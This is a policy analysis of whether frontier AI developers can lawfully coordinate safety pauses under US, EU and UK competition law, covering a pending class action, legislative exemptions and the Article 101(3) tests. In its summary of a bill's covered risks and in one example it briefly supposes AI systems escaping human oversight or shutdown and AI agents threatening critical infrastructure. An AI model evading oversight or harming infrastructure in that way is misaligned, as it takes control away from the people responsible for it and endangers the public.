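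The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. They want triple damages and an order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates, though each company could still slow down by itself. They argue, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the law does not let "competitors ... decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument is very close to the holding in *Professional Engineers*.

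Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based entirely on public evidence, without leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, and the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptances. On this reading, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who said the company was already working with two of its rivals.

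The plaintiffs also use the companies' own statements about antitrust law as evidence. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof of intent.

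This is one of the weaker parts of the case. A company that asks for permission may be waiting for an answer before it agrees to anything. Altman's sentence was about starting to build public confidence in frontier AI, which a company can do without agreeing with its rivals to limit how fast they develop it.

The complaint also has the deeper problem that Amodei never proposed a figure for how much anyone should slow down, and his rivals never promised one. In *Interstate Circuit*, which the plaintiffs can cite, the distributors received specific terms and carried them out. The only commitment that OpenAI clearly matched in September was to admit embedded evaluators, which doesn't limit output.

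Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when AI workers signed the statement about competitive pressure. That statement asked the US government for help, and the law protects joint requests to government. The plaintiffs say they do not object to such requests, or to the companies asking for an exemption. The plaintiffs would have to separate an illegal private agreement from a great deal of lawful lobbying.

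The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss. A subscriber who signed up on 12 September had been paying for six days when the case began. To calculate damages, a court would need to know which models the companies would have released without the alleged agreement and how much more those models would have been worth to subscribers. OpenAI's summer pauses would be especially hard to blame on an agreement, because a security breach and its own tests had already given it reasons to stop.

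A recent ruling in the same federal district gives the plaintiffs some hope. On 14 November 2026, a judge allowed consumers to continue a suit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly cutting the supply of ordinary memory chips. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that the manufacturers said they had each decided independently to cut supply while watching one another like hawks. The judge answered that the alleged conduct was closer to coordination, like "hawks flying in formation".

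But the chip buyers could point to simultaneous production cuts and a 171.8% price increase in one year. The *Buist* plaintiffs had no comparable evidence of a joint slowdown when they sued. If the companies later delay models on matching dates, the next complaint will be stronger.

The reported rulings in *Buist* so far concern procedure, so they reveal little about whether there was an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

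### How threats broke up the net-zero alliances

A joint commitment can collapse long before a court rules on it. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began in 2021 with United Nations support. Its members, about 30 at its peak, promised to move towards insuring only activities with no net greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Munich Re, a founding member, left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk.

On 15 May, the attorneys general of 23 US states warned the alliance's members that it might violate antitrust law. They complained that pressure on customers to cut emissions could raise the cost of insurance and other goods, and demanded documents. AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left before the end of the month. By July the alliance had lost more than half its members, and it stopped requiring the rest to set targets. It closed in April 2024, and a United Nations forum that asks insurers for no commitments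 replaced it.

The banks took longer to leave. In October 2022, 19 attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. All six left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. The alliance weakened its climate requirements in April 2025 and shut down that October.

Antitrust law was probably more decisive for the insurers, who left within weeks of the letter, than for the banks. The banks left just after Trump's election win, and several states had also threatened to withdraw public business from companies they accused of boycotting oil and gas. No court ruled that either alliance was illegal. But a related case made the risk more concrete in August 2025, when a federal judge in Texas allowed most of a lawsuit by Republican-led states against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard to proceed. The states accuse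 the three investment companies of using their shares in competing coal producers to reduce coal output.

Frontier developers have the same difficulty with state officials. As Felstead points out, a federal decision not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general, and private customers can also sue. A pact of three or four developers could also collapse faster than an alliance of 30 insurers. If each developer has promised to slow down only while the others do, a single withdrawal on the advice of cautious lawyers can end the agreement for everyone.

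### Why the terms that make a pause work also prove an agreement

Felstead uses coordinated pausing, in which developers stop similar work after another developer's failed safety test, to show a conflict between enforcing an agreement and complying with antitrust law. An effective pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify other developers, verification and consequences for leaving. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what it required.

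The vaguest promises are the safest legally, but they give rivals nothing to rely on. A plaintiff has trouble showing an agreement when each developer merely says that it supports slowing down. If all the developers sign a contract with a start date and a trustee, they can trust each other more, but the contract becomes the plaintiff's main evidence.

Deposits make the conflict worse. To agree on a deposit like the $800 million in the earlier example, the members would have to write down how much profit the agreement stopped each of them from earning by competing. That document would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff suing them.

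Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also lists sharing sensitive information as an antitrust concern. Verification could require developers to exchange training schedules and computing plans, which would help them coordinate on far more than safety. If evaluators reported only on compliance, this would protect trade secrets and also reduce the danger of such coordination.

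Felstead considers a compromise in which each developer signs its own contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and orders any pause. He finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But if one developer's failed test stops another's work, the contracts still function as a joint limit on output.

The auditor could instead stop only the developer whose model had failed. That would remove much of the legal problem, because each company would be accepting an outside check on its own products. But the developer that stopped would again lose ground to rivals that kept going.

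### The mechanisms ranked by legal risk

The ranking runs from lowest risk to highest. It assumes that no law or regulator has exempted the arrangement, as the Civil Aeronautics Board exempted the airlines' pact. Owning part of a rival falls mainly under a different statute, the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition.

| Mechanism | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
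| One developer's commitment, made without consulting rivals | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Joint lobbying or a legal defence fund | Low | The law protects petitions and genuine lawsuits, and members keep competing |
| Shared safety research and tests | Low | Each developer sets its own pace, though exchanging release plans would add risk |
| Order guarantee from a single customer | Low | A supplier and its customer usually face the rule of reason |
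| Order guarantee from competing customers together | Moderate | The customers have agreed among themselves how to buy |
| Liability pool that charges by accident risk | Moderate | It shares the cost of accidents, but a surcharge on speed could limit output |
| Minority stake in a rival | Moderate | It weakens the reason to compete, and more so as the stake grows |
| Public promise to slow down if rivals do | Moderate | It may be an invitation, and matching replies may complete an agreement |
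| Binding standards written by the leading developers | Moderate to high | They could exclude rivals or turn into a speed limit |
| Compensation pool for halts chosen independently | High | It shares revenue between rivals, and *Safeway* left the full rule of reason open |
| Joint refusal to replace a punished developer | High | Competitors agree to turn away a customer, as the trial lawyers did |
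| Joint pause or speed limit | Very high | It directly limits output and innovation |
| Joint pause with payments between members | Highest | It limits output and also rewards rivals for staying out of the market |

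## Legal routes to permission

Companies that want to slow down together can ask for permission first. In the United States, federal agencies can say that they don't intend to sue, the president can approve an agreement on national defence grounds, and Congress can exempt an agreement or require the same conduct by law. These routes differ most in whom they stop from suing. For example, a letter from the Justice Department could not have stopped the four subscribers who brought *Buist*, the lawsuit over pacing.

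| Route | Antitrust claims that remain | Time needed | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Claims by states and customers | Often months | Only if the Justice Department is willing |
| New collaboration guidelines | Claims by states and customers | An inquiry began in February 2026 | Probably not |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | All, but with lower damages | Notice within 90 days of signing | No |
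| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Very few, if members keep to its terms | About five months in 2020 | Yes, if the president approves |
| Exemption by statute | Any that fall outside its terms | An act of Congress | Yes, if the text allows it |
| Law that orders a pause | Very few | An act of Congress | Yes, without any agreement |

### What the agencies can offer

To get a business review letter, companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which then states whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. The Department reviews only plans, not conduct already under way, and normally publishes both the request and its answer. It can still sue later, although it says it has never prosecuted a company that disclosed everything at the start. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*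 (2026) criticizes both procedures because they often take months.

The two agencies can go faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer public health requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. That July, the Department cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. But those companies wanted to make more medicine sooner. Even working quickly, the Department would find it much harder to approve a pause, which would keep a product off the market.

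General guidelines would spare companies from asking each time. The agencies' 2000 guidelines offered "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later legal developments. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to replace them, and in September the Justice Department was still considering guidance on AI safety.

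Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a pacing agreement. One safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. An agreement among all the leading developers would fail both tests, and neither zone protected agreements that courts treat as illegal per se.

New guidance could at least make it safer to share warnings. In 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about hacking threats. Companies remained nervous because the statement did not bind states or private plaintiffs. Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Mondaq says courts may find such guidance persuasive in private cases. It also warns that the 2014 statement covered technical data, such as attack signatures, which reveal much less about a company's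 plans than a release date does.

### Two laws already in force

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) examines the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and members that have notified the government pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. In the earlier example of subscribers who lost $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. A joint testing centre could fit this law well.

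The Act would not protect a pause, whether a delayed release or a halt in training, because it excludes agreements that restrict output and most limits on members' other research. Felstead proposes that Congress extend the Act to limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided they are temporary, open to scrutiny and subject to review. Just Security adds that the notification procedure suits formal contracts. But a researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model needs to be able to call the rival that day.

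The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could do more to allow a pause. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors after finding a direct threat to preparedness or national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement that harms competition less would achieve the same purpose. Government officials take part in the meetings and keep records. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, even from customers.

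Trump delegated this power in March 2020, and by August an agreement let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods. Shipping companies have a standing agreement to provide vessels to the military. These agreements are meant to increase supply, so using one for a pause would be new. A swarm of AI agents that threatened power grids or hospitals would be a plausible reason to do so. The main obstacle is political, because the president would have to approve the pause and Trump opposes one.

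### A law that orders the pause

If a law makes every developer wait, none of them needs an agreement with a rival. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

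An order like this solves the antitrust problem, but if the secretary stopped only the developer whose model was dangerous, that developer would still lose ground to its competitors. Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid this by applying to every frontier company. A general duty to take reasonable precautions would also avoid it. Senators were negotiating such a duty in September, along with a government power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to succeed, since Trump had said that existing powers were adequate.

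Legislation is also slow. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June and split it into 11 bills so each could go to the right committee. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" but hoped for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act and might proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

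A state could order a pause too. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has exempted anticompetitive conduct from federal antitrust law when a state clearly adopts it as its own policy. If private companies run the arrangement, state officials must actively supervise it. In 2015 North Carolina's dental board lost this protection because practising dentists controlled it and no state official supervised the conduct at issue. A standards body run by frontier developers would also need active state supervision to be protected. The June draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models.

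### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

The most direct attempt to permit a pause is a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that distill American models. Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

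The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* goes well beyond distillation. It would exempt the exchange of information and assistance about certain AI risks. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce those risks. There are six:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
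- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security, public health or safety.
- People substantially lose the ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
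- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those dangers or serves one of the four countries.

A pause after a model fails a test for hacking or biological weapons would easily qualify, but a pause to protect jobs would not. A broader pacing agreement might qualify, because Amodei's main reason for one is that AI increasingly helps build its successors.

Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice of the risk and their planned limits, but they would not have to wait for a reply. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might not learn why a product was late.

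The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so customers could still sue, and the companies would have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served another purpose. That could be difficult for a developer that had also saved money on computing power or gained time to fix a disappointing model. If the defence failed, the ordinary rules would apply, including triple damages.

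The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a genuine safety pause by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Dangerous Chinese AI is one of those risks, so an administration opposed to slowing down could argue that a pause helps Chinese developers catch up. The companies would then have to defend their estimate of China's progress in court.

| Arrangement | Would the bill protect it? |
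|---|---|
| Warning rivals about a dangerous capability | Yes, with controls on how they use the information |
| Shared safety tests | Yes, if they concern a covered risk |
| Joint pause after a failed test | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department |
| General speed limit | Possibly, if the companies can tie it to a covered risk |
| Compensation pool | Doubtful |
| Refusal to replace a punished developer | Almost certainly not |

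The bill does not mention payments between companies. A pool's lawyers could argue that compensation is part of an agreement to pause, since a developer may refuse to stop without it. They could also point to the definition of "assistance", which includes "other resources" besides software, hardware, data and staff. But a court could easily decide that sharing revenue is a separate purpose. Members would also need to exchange sales and cost figures to calculate a windfall payment, and the bill's protection for information sharing excludes price and cost data. A fixed monthly payment would avoid most of that exchange, but members could still face a claim that they were paying a rival to stay out of the market.

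*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), the sponsors' summary of the bill, lists boycotts and market division among the practices that would remain illegal. In the bill itself, that express exclusion applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreed delays. If two rivals agreed that one would delay a medical model and the other a coding model, the exclusion would not stop them from claiming protection, although they would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose. Congress could close this gap by applying the exclusion to agreed delays as well.

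The protection was weaker in an earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June. That version covered exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but did not expressly cover an agreement to delay. Companies had to notify both the attorney general and the FTC, and either could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. The July bill expressly protects agreements, leaves out the FTC and requires the attorney general to prove the case for an injunction if the companies have met their own burden.

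### Whether the exemption survived in the defence bill

Supporters tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the title suggests that they had since lost it.

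The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, a day before Banks and Schiff introduced theirs. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By 4 December the two chambers had still not released the final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders had agreed to include three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. There was therefore no confirmation that the exemption had survived, and developers could not rely on it.

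The separate Banks–Schiff bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the bill has supporters in both parties, but Trump could still veto it.

An exemption that passes may not last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which this bill imitates, was temporary. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft included a renewal of that law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

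### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wants the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. The best evidence that companies need one is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. Distillation is an unusually good test of the need for a waiver because every American developer wants to stop it, and none would have to slow down to share the signs of an attack.

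Just Security also describes a case in which the lack of an exemption puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. A 2026 executive order asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. If one company offered 90 days on its own, it might lose customers to rivals that offered 30. If the companies agreed on 90 days together, they would be limiting output. The article is not neutral, because its writers helped develop the proposal behind the Banks–Schiff bill, but the example doesn't depend on their good faith.

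Altman thinks companies can start without an exemption, and they have already done a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead notes that they used models that were already public, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Waiting for Congress to permit joint tests or embedded evaluators would delay useful work and might give reluctant companies an excuse not to act.

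Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objects to combining an exemption with new rules. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. An exemption could let established companies compete less with one another while regulation kept newcomers out. The Banks–Schiff bill would not require newcomers to obtain a licence, which partly answers his objection. Ferguson may also be open to guidance, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024.

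Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to the 2014 statement on hacking threats as a model. The offer is practical because the Department could look at a particular plan instead of arguing about safety in general.

Two former antitrust officials from the Biden administration also oppose an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". If regulators enforced those laws against every developer, each would have to take care whatever its rivals did. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. His claim that companies don't need to coordinate may well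 be true of an ordinary defect, which a company can fix alone, but it is less convincing in a race where each company would slow down only if the others did.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Hanley and Rao want to set a structure for safety talks until better political leadership arrives. Companies have an obvious interest in blaming the law for their own reluctance to slow down. But this could also be an argument for a narrow exemption, because a company that had one could no longer use antitrust law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the bill, makes that point about companies that stay silent about threats.

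Most of the antitrust experts polled in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not publish their number, so the poll is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

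Much of this disagreement disappears if permission to talk is treated separately from permission to slow down. Prompt guidance could free most companies to share warnings and tests, as most of the experts wanted, but it could not free them to pause together. One expert noted that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, an agency could promise not to sue over a pause, but customers could still sue and win. Amodei therefore has the stronger case on a pause, and protection for one would have to come from Congress or from the president's powers under the Defense Production Act.

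### A minimum standard and a ceiling in Europe

European law gives companies more room to argue that an agreement does good. Article 101 of the EU's main competition rules forbids agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions limits on technical development. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies can prove four things:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
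2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies still face competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Washing-machine makers met this test in 1999. Companies with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines, which made up roughly a tenth of the market. The European Commission calculated that buyers who had to pay more for a new machine would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It estimated the environmental benefits to society at more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The manufacturers continued to compete on price, brand and performance.

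In 2021, by contrast, the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and all three companies had the technology to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and so assured one another that none would compete by cleaning more thoroughly. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

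The washing-machine makers had set a minimum and left each other free to do better, while the carmakers had set a ceiling. The Commission did accept some of the carmakers' cooperation. For example, it allowed a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, because a common part did not prevent any of them from making a cleaner car.

A pacing agreement has features of both. It sets a minimum level of safety, as the washing-machine agreement did for efficiency, but it also limits how fast capabilities may improve. The developers would have to persuade the Commission that the limit was necessary to achieve the minimum. They would have a better chance if the agreement let each developer resume improving capabilities as soon as it had met the minimum, because a developer's speed would then depend on its own safety work.

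### The EU and UK guidance on sustainability

The chapter on sustainability agreements in the Commission's 2023 guidelines provides a safe harbour for common standards that meet certain conditions. The process of setting the standard must be open to all interested competitors, and joining must be voluntary. Members must be free to exceed its requirements, companies outside the agreement must have access to the standard, and members may exchange only the sensitive information needed for the standard. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members' combined market share must not exceed 20%.

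The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but they do not mention slowing AI. A common test for dangerous capabilities might fit the safe harbour. A joint limit on the speed of AI development almost certainly would not, because it would delay better products and the participating companies would together have far more than 20% of the market. Those companies would instead have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

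UK law has the same four conditions. The Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 guidance covers only environmental agreements. It is most permissive for those that fight climate change, where companies can count the benefits to everyone in the UK, including people who never buy the product. Companies can also discuss a plan with the Authority in advance, and it does not expect to fine them if they follow its advice. Frontier developers would find both provisions very useful, but the Authority would first have to extend them to AI safety.

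### What a safety pact would have to prove

To prove a benefit, the developers would need evidence that a particular pause reduces a particular danger. An independent evaluator's report on a failed test would help much more than a general forecast about AI. The developers would also need to show what safety work they planned to do during the pause, because merely postponing the danger would produce little benefit.

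Giving consumers a fair share of the benefits is probably the hardest condition to meet. EU guidance allows companies to count benefits to society, but only those that reach consumers in the affected market, and these must at least make up for the consumers' loss. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority applied similar reasoning to an agreement among supermarkets and producers to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It estimated that shoppers valued the improvements at about €0.82 a kilogram, while the extra cost was €1.46, so the agreement failed the test.

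Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint pause delays a new model for 50 million European subscribers, and each loses €4 of value, or €200 million in all. The pause also reduces the chance of an accident that would do €100 billion of damage in Europe from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents an average of €500 million in damage.

| Share of the damage that subscribers would bear | Benefit to subscribers | Loss to subscribers | Fair share? |
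|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €100 million | €200 million | No |
| 40% | €200 million | €200 million | Just |
| 60% | €300 million | €200 million | Yes |

Society gains €300 million in every row, but the pact passes only if subscribers would bear at least 40% of the damage. If the UK's approach to climate agreements applied, all €500 million would count. Pacts to prevent the most dangerous accidents might be the easiest to justify, because a catastrophe that affected everybody would also affect every subscriber.

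To show that the pause was indispensable, the developers would have to explain why none of them could stop alone. They could point to the competitive penalty, and the EU guidelines accept that companies may need to cooperate when the first to act would be at a disadvantage. But the Commission could ask whether a shorter pause would be enough. It would also reject the argument where EU law already required the precaution, since every competitor would have to take it anyway. The executives' reports that the 2026 pauses hurt their companies would help the developers' case if the executives could support them with figures.

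Finally, the developers would have to keep competing. As evidence of this, they could point to competition on price, reliability and customer service, and to any models outside the agreement. A compensation pool would make this harder, since members that share the profit from winning customers have less reason to compete for them.

The washing-machine makers could submit their agreement to the European Commission and wait for a decision. The EU abolished that procedure in 2004, so companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and a mistake can cost them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The Commission may give informal guidance on a new question, but its guidance does not bind national courts.

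An American exemption would not protect developers from EU or UK law, which applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect those markets. Developers could leave Europe out of a joint delay in releasing a model, but a training pause would hold back the next model everywhere, so it would need to be lawful in the US, the EU and the UK.
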